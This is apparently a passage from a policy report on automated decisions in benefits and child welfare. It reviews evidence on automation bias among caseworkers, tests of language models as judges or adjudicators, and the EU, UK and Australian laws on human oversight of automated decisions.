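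Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. The teams' notes give this some support, because teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. The tool helped mostly in difficult cases, such as those where the teams noted uncertainty.

The trial compared workers who had a score with workers who did not. It had no group in which the score alone determined who was investigated, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead simulated a policy in which the county investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this policy did no better than workers who had the score, though for realistic effects of an investigation the difference was not statistically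 significant. The policy would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did. The simulation is some evidence against removing the workers, but it is weaker than the trial's evidence for giving them a score.

Earlier drafts made stronger claims. One reported a highly significant reduction in the differences in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged groups, but that result came from a software error, and the corrected reduction is not statistically significant. Another suggested that workers with the tool had moved investigations away from high-scoring children. That result disappeared when Grimon and Mills excluded 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool.

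### Teams that explained the score away

Recordings from Douglas County, also in Colorado, give a less flattering picture of how workers use scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of team discussions about 207 reports, some of which came with a score. The teams accepted without question scores that matched their own views, and they found mid-range scores useless. When a high or low score contradicted them, they usually looked for reasons why the tool was wrong. They changed only two decisions because of a score.

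In one of those cases, a team had decided not to investigate possible physical abuse. A score of 16 prompted a worker to point out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were handling an earlier report about the same child.

Many of the reasons the teams gave for dismissing scores were sensible. The tool could not account for a recent divorce, for instance, or an injury described in the new report. But a team can use the same reasons to dismiss a correct score. Eiermann and colleagues did not follow the children afterwards, so their study cannot show how often that happened.

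The score seems to have mattered more in the randomised trial, perhaps partly because teams there checked it earlier. A team member read out the allegation and checked the score, and then the team discussed what to do. Douglas County's teams discussed the report and reached a view before they looked at the score. This protects their independence, but by then the score can do little to direct their attention, and they may already be inclined to defend their decision.

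### What these workers had that benefit officials often lack

Allegheny's workers came close to meeting the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. They had information that the score did not include, whereas Michigan's unemployment staff often had only an unanswered questionnaire. Allegheny's workers also knew how to interpret the records, unlike HMRC's temporary staff. They consulted each other about difficult reports, and at least two people considered each one.

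Allegheny's workers and supervisors had to justify disagreeing with the computer, yet they declined to investigate about a third of the reports marked as mandatory. Polish clerks, who also had to give reasons, changed fewer than 4% of their computer's results. Having to give reasons therefore does not always stop people from disagreeing. Allegheny's staff may have disagreed more readily because the county could investigate fewer than half of its reports, so choosing between families was already the workers' main task. A benefit official who processes one claim at a time seldom has to make such comparisons.

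This kind of review takes a lot of staff time. Douglas County's teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, so a team of five uses an hour of staff time per case. HMRC opened as many as 5,200 Child Benefit enquiries in a week, and giving each the same attention would have taken about 140 full-time staff.

According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, before the tool arrived even Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had recommended for investigation or turned away. They needed that information to improve, and without it a worker who had wrongly dismissed a report might never have discovered the mistake.

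The skill that protected children during the software fault may not last. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less-experienced screeners' decisions matched the score more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without it. If newer workers learn to judge families partly from the score, a similar fault could do more harm once the senior staff have left. The county could check for this by having new screeners assess old reports without a score and then telling them what happened to the children.

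## Experiments on whether people follow bad algorithmic advice

Allegheny County's software fault showed that experienced screeners can resist a wrong score, but no one had randomly assigned the wrong scores to families. In an experiment, researchers decide who sees bad advice and can compare those people with others who see good advice, advice from a human, or none. Experiments are less realistic, however, because participants usually decide invented cases and no one loses a benefit if they get one wrong.

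### Dutch tests with an algorithm and a human adviser

In 2023 the public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands. Participants assessed teachers after receiving a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer to machines in particular, the first group should have followed the prediction more often. The groups did not differ significantly in the first experiment, with 605 participants, the second, with 904, or the third, with 1,345 civil servants.

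This design measures only how much more people defer to an algorithm than to a colleague. Suppose 80% of officials would reach the right answer alone, but only 60% do so after bad advice from either source. The experiment would show no automation bias, even though the algorithm's advice had turned a quarter of the right answers into wrong ones.

The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Following a machine's advice more readily when it matches one's existing beliefs or stereotypes is called selective adherence. However, participants did the same with the human expert's advice, so the algorithm had not created the prejudice or made it noticeably worse.

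The civil servants in the third experiment showed no selective adherence. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because the third experiment differed from the second in both timing and participants, and there was no earlier group of civil servants to compare them with. Officials may also have learned which answers look prejudiced in a survey. The scandal is less useful for explaining why the civil servants showed no automation bias, since participants in the first two experiments showed none either.

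The scandal had not turned Dutch officials against algorithmic advice in general, either. *Just Like I Thought*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, tested 124 police officers in May and June 2021, a few months after the government had resigned. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each chose one of two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended either the place that police experience favoured, such as one near a motorway for the robbery, or the other one. Average trust in the advice was between 4.7 and 5.3 on a seven-point scale in every group.

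Officers trusted the advice about 0.38 points more when it agreed with their professional judgement. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation, so the 0.38-point difference corresponds to only about 10% higher odds. Selten and colleagues conclude that front-line officials can correct faulty systems to some extent. But the scenarios had no verified right answer, and an officer who rejects any advice that contradicts experience will reject unexpected but correct advice as well as mistakes.

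### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger test of discriminatory advice, in hiring and lending rather than welfare. The participants were private-sector professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" models used neither characteristic.

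In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third got advice from a fair model, a third from a generic model, and the rest got none. They were told plainly that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

 The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected the grade, so a professional could see a woman lose marks for being a woman.

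Professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, but neither model had much influence on any single choice. Even when the model's grades favoured one applicant by two points, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant had performed, so most would have earned more by always following the advice.

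A weak influence in the same direction can still change the overall result. Professionals favoured women when they worked without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants, while the fair model did not remove their existing nationality bias.

The Commission's summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim. The second needs a qualification, because the professionals ignored so much of the generic model's advice that they probably discriminated less against women than the model would have by itself. There was also little sign that having a model made people more willing to act on their own prejudices, since personal preferences affected choices about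 equally with the fair model, the generic model and no model.

### The right to adjust a result

Agencies often let staff adjust an algorithm's output, hoping this will make them more willing to use it. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this online by giving 292 people a prediction task. Participants could take a recommendation from an algorithm or from another, equally accurate participant, and they preferred the algorithm 66% of the time. Some had to accept the recommendation unchanged, while others could monitor and adjust it. Being able to adjust it raised the preference for the algorithm by seven percentage points.

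It also made the final predictions less accurate, because participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was among the least accurate. For review to be useful, people need to be more likely to intervene in those cases.

Sele and Chugunova expect the result to depend on the reviewer's expertise and on whether the reviewer can examine the information behind the recommendation. An Australian aged-care assessor who has just interviewed the applicant has both the expertise and the information. The experiment does not show that every right to override is harmful, but an agency should not take its staff's enthusiasm for an adjustable system as evidence that their adjustments help.

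### Food-stamp caseworkers and a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), a Los Angeles study, is the most direct test of language-model advice in social services. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations who help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food-stamp rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers asked them not to use Google or other tools.

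Thirty-one caseworkers answered the questions on their own, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared correct and incorrect suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%. Food-stamp auditors had checked the right answers.

Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right, and those with a chatbot averaged 70%. The questions were hard enough that even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised the score by eight percentage points.

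The average does not show what happened when the suggestion was wrong. Gosciak and colleagues compared answers to the 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen an incorrect suggestion. The last column, calculated from their results, is the share of suggestions that must be correct for the chatbot to do more good than harm.

| Questions | Right without chatbot | Right after correct suggestion | Right after incorrect suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to help |
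|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

For easy questions, the break-even accuracy p solves

85.4p + 29.7(1 − p) = 75, which gives p ≈ 0.81.

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where caseworkers least needed help. Of every 100 caseworkers answering an easy question, about 45 who would have been right on their own gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. The 81% figure is rough because there were only four easy questions, but it matters in practice because the real chatbot on which the experiment was based also made mistakes. It got 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions right, and 76% when the researchers put a sample of them in open-ended form, though it may do better on easy questions than on hard ones.

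Caseworkers also rejected good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust, but the same caseworkers had accepted many wrong suggestions. They seem to have made both mistakes because they could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they agreed with a poor chatbot about as often as with a good one.

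Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* gives the improvement as 40%, a relative figure that roughly matches the 21-point rise from 49%. It also describes a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles in which caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time.

Knowing the subject only partly protects people from following bad advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports that community health workers in India, answering unambiguous questions about matters such as vaccination schedules, followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones. They were 2.7 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one (41.3% against 15.3%). If they corrected every wrong answer they rejected, but replaced every right answer they rejected with a wrong one, their review would reduce errors only if more than 27% of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

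A smaller trial in Colorado involved benefit officials but did not test wrong advice. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), eight unemployment-insurance adjudicators wrote follow-up questions for old claims, with a language model's help in some weeks and without it in others. The model saved an average of four seconds per claim, which was not statistically significant. Quality reviewers who did not know which drafts had involved the model showed no clear preference. All eight adjudicators still called the model useful, which is another reason to measure results as well as satisfaction.

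### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with a human adviser, while Gosciak and colleagues compared a chatbot with no adviser, so the Los Angeles caseworkers might have followed a colleague's wrong advice just as often. The distinction makes little difference to a claimant, but it matters to an agency choosing between software and a second official.

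People who trust a machine too little on average can still follow its incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what information participants had. The Dutch participants had contradictory evidence in front of them, whereas the Los Angeles caseworkers had only their memory of the rules. Child-protection screeners, who did resist wrong scores, could open the county's records. But the European professionals still followed the generic model when they could see it penalising women, perhaps because they were paid for picking high performers. In later interviews, participants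 said they saw their role as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines.

Experiments are worst at imitating a system that is nearly always right. In the Los Angeles experiment, up to 47% of the suggestions a caseworker saw were wrong. If only 1% had been wrong, 94 caseworkers answering 45 questions each would have seen about 42 wrong suggestions between them, and nearly two-thirds of the caseworkers would have seen none. Researchers therefore make errors common enough to study. Agreement with the chatbot stayed stable over the 45 questions, but these took less than half an hour, at a median of 37 seconds each. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias occurs mainly in fields where people have long used very reliable systems. Officials who have seen a tool work well for years may behave quite differently from volunteers who have just started using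 it.

Most of these experiments also test only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, the software fails to flag a problem and the person does not look for one. A benefits tool that overlooks an underpayment would cause this kind of error, and a reviewer who sees only flagged cases cannot catch it.

### Which remedies have evidence

Explanations have had disappointing results. In the Dutch police experiment, half of the recommendations came with a short reason, for example that robbers often flee by motorway. The reasons raised trust by 0.13 points on the seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant, and the effect did not clearly depend on whether the advice matched the officers' judgement. More trust would have been a success only if officers had also become better at recognising mistakes. The Joint Research Centre gave explanations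 to everyone who had a model, so its experiment cannot show whether they helped.

**Warnings** seem no more effective. The European professionals had been warned that the generic model could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the fair one. This was not a strict test, because everyone who used the generic model had received the warning. The result does fit the earlier finding, though, that warnings about a reoffending score had no significant effect. Gosciak and colleagues add that a warning may also reduce trust in correct suggestions. A general warning does not help a caseworker identify which suggestions are wrong.

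If a chatbot marks one answer as 95% certain and another as 55%, a caseworker could in principle tell which one to check. But the percentages must be accurate, and the caseworker needs some way to check the doubtful answer. Gosciak and colleagues cite research in which confidence scores failed to improve accuracy when people and models made similar mistakes. They are now testing whether exact quotations from the policy manual help. Quotations seem promising because they give the caseworker independent evidence, but only if there is time to read them.

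**Deciding before seeing the advice** has direct experimental support. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked people to judge defendants and showed them a supposed AI system's support either before or after they made their own judgement. Incorrect support did more harm when it came first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that interfaces designed to make people think for themselves reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. An agency that has staff decide first will lose some of the time it hoped the software would save, and staff who have committed themselves to an answer may explain away a correct warning.

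The effect of **training** is much harder to assess. The West Point cadets accepted less bad advice than the public, but they also differ from the public in many other ways. The Los Angeles caseworkers' accuracy was only weakly related to their years of experience. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for guidance on when to override a model and feedback on whether their decisions were right. Both requests are sensible, and an agency could test them by training a random half of its reviewers and then planting errors in everyone's work.

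The evidence for **accountability** is older but better. *Computer Says No* (2021) and De-Arteaga and colleagues both cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias. In the best-known experiment, a flight simulation published in 2000 by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer such errors. It matters what reviewers are accountable for. Polish clerks, for example, were accountable for overrides instead of accuracy. A benefits agency could come closer to the experiment by auditing a random sample of each reviewer's decisions.

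Most of the evidence for giving **fewer cases to each reviewer** is indirect. *Computer Says No* cites a review of research that linked a lower mental workload to less automation bias, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite findings that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. None of the experiments on benefits staff varied the caseload. The Colorado trial is suggestive, because its adjudicators had no backlog to clear. Quality reviewers compared the questions these adjudicators wrote without AI with those the agency had originally sent. In 105 comparisons, they preferred the adjudicators' questions 56% of the time and the originals 26% of the time. Magesh and colleagues caution that the eight adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or may have taken more care because they knew they were in a trial. A state could test whether smaller caseloads help by giving some adjudicators,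 chosen at random, half the usual number of claims for a few months.

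## Language models as judges: are newer systems less rigid?

The caseworkers in Los Angeles could reject their chatbot's suggestions. An agency could go further and let a language model decide. One good reason to do so is that a language model can read a letter from a claimant who missed a deadline because her father had died. Michigan's MiDAS had no way to take in such a letter, and a Polish clerk would have had to fit the death into a fixed list of answers. But a language model might still give the death more or less weight than a human official would.

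The best-known experiments on this come from courts, where researchers could give a model a case that real judges had already decided.

### The war-crimes appeal

The first of these cases was a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide it. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Each judge saw one of the four versions. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges never mentioned the defendant's character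 in their written reasons.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-4o and found the opposite pattern. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and the defendant's character did not. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did.

The researchers then tried to make the model behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another prompt told it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary written by Anthropic's Claude and lightly edited by Posner and Saran, infers that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. A few failed prompts can't establish that, since different training might change the behaviour without changing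 the architecture.

Posner offered a better explanation in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He argued that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, which don't show what actually moved the judges. The original experiment fits this well, because the judges left the defendant's character out of the reasons they gave. A model that learned from such opinions would learn to leave it out too.

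The finding about the judges is less certain than the finding about the model. Only 31 judges took part, so the 45-point difference reflects the decisions of about seven people and has a margin of error of roughly 30 points either way. A larger experiment did not produce the same result.

### The car accident and the newer model

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, asked 61 federal judges to decide which state's law applied in an invented case about a car accident involving more than one state. In half of the conditions, the judges were given a rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. In the other half, they were given a standard, which left them more to work out because they had to identify the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers again varied which party was sympathetic.

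They found no effect of sympathy this time, and at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions. According to their summary, posted by Lutzi (2023), judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the old rule instead, and judges in both groups leaned somewhat towards the plaintiff. Klerman and Spamann had noted in a 2021 draft that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it.

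In their 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5, which applied the law correctly every time, whether the case called for the rule or the standard. These two experiments suggest that more capable models are more reliably formalist.

### Dogmatic, or more lawful than the judges?

The models may be dogmatic. Experienced judges know when following precedent would produce an injustice, and students have yet to learn this. Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. Alternatively, the judges may have let an irrelevant fact influence a criminal appeal and then written opinions that concealed it, while the model did what judges are supposed to do, which an unlikeable defendant would probably prefer.

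The right reading depends on whether the law grants discretion. In April 2022, Australia's Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the law on cancelling job-seeker payments. Before then, an official who decided that a job seeker's hardship was not a reasonable excuse and cancelled the payment was applying the law. After the change, an official who made the same decision on the same facts was breaking the law if they had not considered whether the hardship made the penalty inappropriate.

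The follow-up has a similar difficulty because Posner and Saran, like Klerman and Spamann, counted any departure from the law as an error. They acknowledged that when the law is a standard, a judge who departs from it may be using the discretion it allows. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore have been legitimate decisions.

The war-crimes experiment also deliberately made sympathy legally irrelevant, so it cannot show how GPT-4o would treat a bereavement under a law that excuses people for "good cause". A better experiment for benefit agencies would vary both the claimant's hardship and the wording of the law. If a model recognizes when the law allows discretion, serious hardship should change some of its decisions when the law uses "may" but none when it uses "must". Ignoring hardship under both wordings would mean the model is too rigid, while giving way to it under both would mean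 the model does not follow the law.

### Fewer rigid mistakes, but a larger share

*JusticeAxis*, a benchmark from October 2026 (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to this because it uses criminal cases, in which judges usually have some discretion over the sentence. The researchers collected 256 concluded cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote up three judgments: the court's actual decision, a rigid one that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and an "ungrounded" one that rested on unsupported legal arguments. The researchers gave models the evidence and the relevant law for 128 of the cases, then checked which judgment each model's outcome was closest to in type and sentence length.

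The table converts their percentages into numbers of cases. A miss is a case where the model's outcome was closer to one of the two faulty judgments than to the court's.

| Model | Misses out of 128 | Towards the rigid judgment | Towards the ungrounded judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
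| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84 | 26 | 58 |

Tu and colleagues emphasise that the commercial models, the first four, fail mostly by being rigid, while the open-weight models fail mostly by inventing grounds. This is true as a share of each model's mistakes, though Gemini's 12 misses are too few to establish a direction. The counts are more encouraging. GPT-5.6 made seven rigid mistakes and Qwen made 19, so the stronger model was less rigid overall. Rigid mistakes are a larger share of GPT-5.6's total because it made proportionally even fewer mistakes of other kinds.

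How a developer sets up a model also affects how rigidly it decides. The researchers built a system around Qwen in which separate agents established each element of the offence before another agent decided. The system also included notes on how courts had treated similar circumstances. Qwen's rigid misses fell from 19 to 12, and its ungrounded misses fell from 39 to 7. Posner and Saran had failed to change GPT-4o's behaviour with instructions alone.

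This benchmark treats the court's decision as correct, though the court may have been too rigid or too lenient. The cases were also public, so the models may have been trained on some of them.

### Missing facts and missed exceptions

Benefit decisions often go wrong earlier, before anyone has found out what happened. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, worked with Colorado's labour department to write unemployment claims that were clearly eligible, clearly ineligible, or missing a fact an adjudicator would need. In one case, an employer had dismissed a worker for using drugs at work. The law set five requirements, and the researchers left out the information for one of them.

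Researchers tested four leading AI platforms, each with access to the statutes and the state's official guidance. When facts were missing, the platforms identified the gap only 15% of the time on average, and otherwise decided anyway. MiDAS had similarly treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud, but the language models had guidance explaining what an adjudicator needs to know.

More elaborate prompts, including explicit instructions to hold back when information was missing, improved results in these cases but made the models withhold decisions in clear ones. A more rigid procedure worked better and made the system less likely to decide without enough information. The system lists the legal requirements, checks each against the facts, and decides only if the facts settle all of them. Otherwise, it reports what is missing. This procedure reached 89% accuracy overall. Afane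 and colleagues point out that the legal software of the 1980s and 1990s also stopped when information was missing, because a decision tree with an empty branch could not continue.

A checklist helps less with weighing facts. In another of the paper's examples, a worker resigns after a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, where the usual rate is $32 to $38. The claim depends partly on whether the cut was "unreasonable", and under the guidance, adjudicators should consider the employer's finances, economic conditions and whether everyone in the same job took the cut. The procedure can identify which of these facts are missing, but someone still has to obtain them and decide how much they count.

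Exceptions written into the law are a different problem, because applying them takes no discretion. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested language models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". The researchers' company, Aethis, sells a rule engine as the alternative, so it has an interest in the models failing. On the English-language requirement for UK immigration, leading models were right in all 43 scenarios. On an invented statute about certifying spacecraft, with exceptions nested three deep, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 61 of 68 scenarios in March 2026. In the other seven, it wrongly rejected an eligible applicant, and it was wrong every time when the researchers ran each of those seven ten more times.

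Prompting the model to check every exemption independently reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but increased wrongful approvals from zero to 20.

When Simpson and colleagues repeated the original test in April, the error rate had fallen from about 10% to 1.5%, or one scenario. The model's name had not changed and nobody had announced an update. This is good evidence that better models can correct this sort of rigidity, at least on this test. But an agency that audited the model in March would not have known how it behaved in April, and the next unannounced change could raise the error rate.

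### The same claim, decided twice

Rigid software at least gives identical claims identical answers. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested whether language models do the same, using questionnaires from households seeking homelessness services in St. Louis. Two models compared the households in pairs to decide which was more vulnerable, and the researchers combined the comparisons into a ranking. They did this twice with each model. For families, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.13 with one model and 0.28 with the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

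The rankings also had little relation to the city's vulnerability scores. For families, neither the scores nor the models predicted much better than chance who had received intensive help. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters because the researchers could not send confidential records to a cloud service. The researchers also tried larger models on ten published pairs of households, and these gave much more consistent answers from one run to the next. The small models' results are therefore a poor guide to what the best current systems can do, but an agency with strict privacy rules might also be unable to use a cloud service.

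Consistent answers can still be poorly reasoned. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 physicians and psychologists with seven models on who should receive support for neurodevelopmental disorders. In both groups, ratings of how well a patient functioned were not significantly associated with the decision about support. The models rated their own intellectual humility higher than the experts rated theirs, but these ratings were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were, so a model's modest tone should not reassure an agency.

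Researchers sometimes measure models against the average of human decisions, which can make the models look better than they are. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. Suppose five judges would give the same offender two, three, four, five and six years. Their average is four years, and their sentences differ from it by an average of 1.2 years, so a model that chose four and a half years would score better than the judges typically do. This would be true even if the judge who chose two years had noticed something important that the others had missed. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence. Less variation would still help an offender who would otherwise have been sentenced by the harshest judge.

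Different models can also disagree, so an agency's choice of model can affect how its cases are decided. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, calls that choice an exercise of legal judgment. The format of the prompt can matter too. Simpson and colleagues found that sensitivity to it accounted for much of GPT-5.4's shortfall on a set of standard legal tasks.

Testing for unequal treatment of groups requires borderline cases, because a name is unlikely to change the result of a clear one. In one test in *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, the loan applicant has a credit score 12 points below the threshold and slightly too much debt, so a model could reasonably choose either further review or refusal. The researchers then vary the name. Another test has the model summarise an asylum claim in at most 100 words for the officer who will judge its credibility. This is worth testing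 because omitting one frightening detail could determine the outcome, even though the officer formally makes the decision.

A model that reads letters may also favour people who write well. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a model acting as judge receives the facts and the arguments that another model has written for each side. An agency could borrow this design, keeping a claimant's hardship the same and varying only how well the letter describes it.

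### Half of government services

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to run half of its government services on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. The risk to claimants depends on which services the plan includes, because stopping someone's income often calls for discretion, while renewing a driving licence seldom does.

Henry Farrell, whose work with Fourcade on classification was discussed earlier, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in 2026 that AI will not produce a bureaucracy without humans. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) supports this. It finds that child-welfare caseworkers reach decisions through repeated discussion with colleagues and supervisors, a process that language models alone do not replicate. Practitioners on the research team did think the models could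 help find important information in case files. People also have to choose the model, write the checklist of requirements and notice when an unannounced update changes the results.

The objection is that all these people can work for an agency without any of them deciding a claim. In Michigan, unemployment agency employees opened some of the cases that MiDAS then automatically closed as fraud. A government could employ thousands of people to buy, test and supervise its models and still give none of them the authority to read a bereaved claimant's letter and change the result.

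## Laws that require, or remove, human judgement

The EU restricted fully automated decisions in a 1995 directive and strengthened the restriction in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. Many other countries have since copied the restriction, but in 2026 New Zealand and Australia passed laws that let computers make more decisions about benefits and disability support.

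### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way, as stopping a benefit clearly does. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the person has explicitly agreed, or EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result, as Lyons, Velloso and Miller explain in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021). Public agencies mostly rely on the third exception, which requires the authorising law to include suitable safeguards. Parliaments can therefore usually authorise automated benefit decisions.

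An agency can also avoid a rule on decisions made "solely" by automated means by having an official approve every result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general outline, treating the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

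The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The judges reasoned that applicants would otherwise have no protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency, which could, would have no duties to them under Article 22.

The ruling concerned one company passing a score to another, and courts have yet to settle how far it applies within a public agency. If they apply the same test, they will need evidence of what staff do with a score. Polish clerks changed fewer than 4% of profiles, which suggests that job centres drew strongly on the computer's result. Supervisors in Allegheny County rejected about a third of the labels that called for an investigation, so the same argument would be harder to make there. The SCHUFA test might not cover the Dutch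 childcare case, because the risk score determined whose application officials checked, but they never saw it.

### What a reviewer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules about the reviewer. It classes AI that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. A separate article requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

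These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 changes to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits.

Awareness does little to correct automation bias. The European hiring and lending professionals knew that one of their models could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the fair one. The Act also leaves out much of the software behind the worst scandals, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. A European system like Robodebt, which divided annual pay by 26, would probably fall outside the Act. The GDPR would still apply, since Article 22 covers automated decisions of any kind.

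Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to automate significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers.

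Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already explained in its 2020 guidance what it meant by "meaningful" human review. A decision still falls under Article 22 if a person has merely "rubberstamped" it. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, and must weigh the computer's recommendation alongside all other available information. HMRC would have struggled to meet that standard in autumn 2025. Its staff made each Child Benefit suspension by hand, but HMRC had postponed the employment check most likely to reveal a wrong match.

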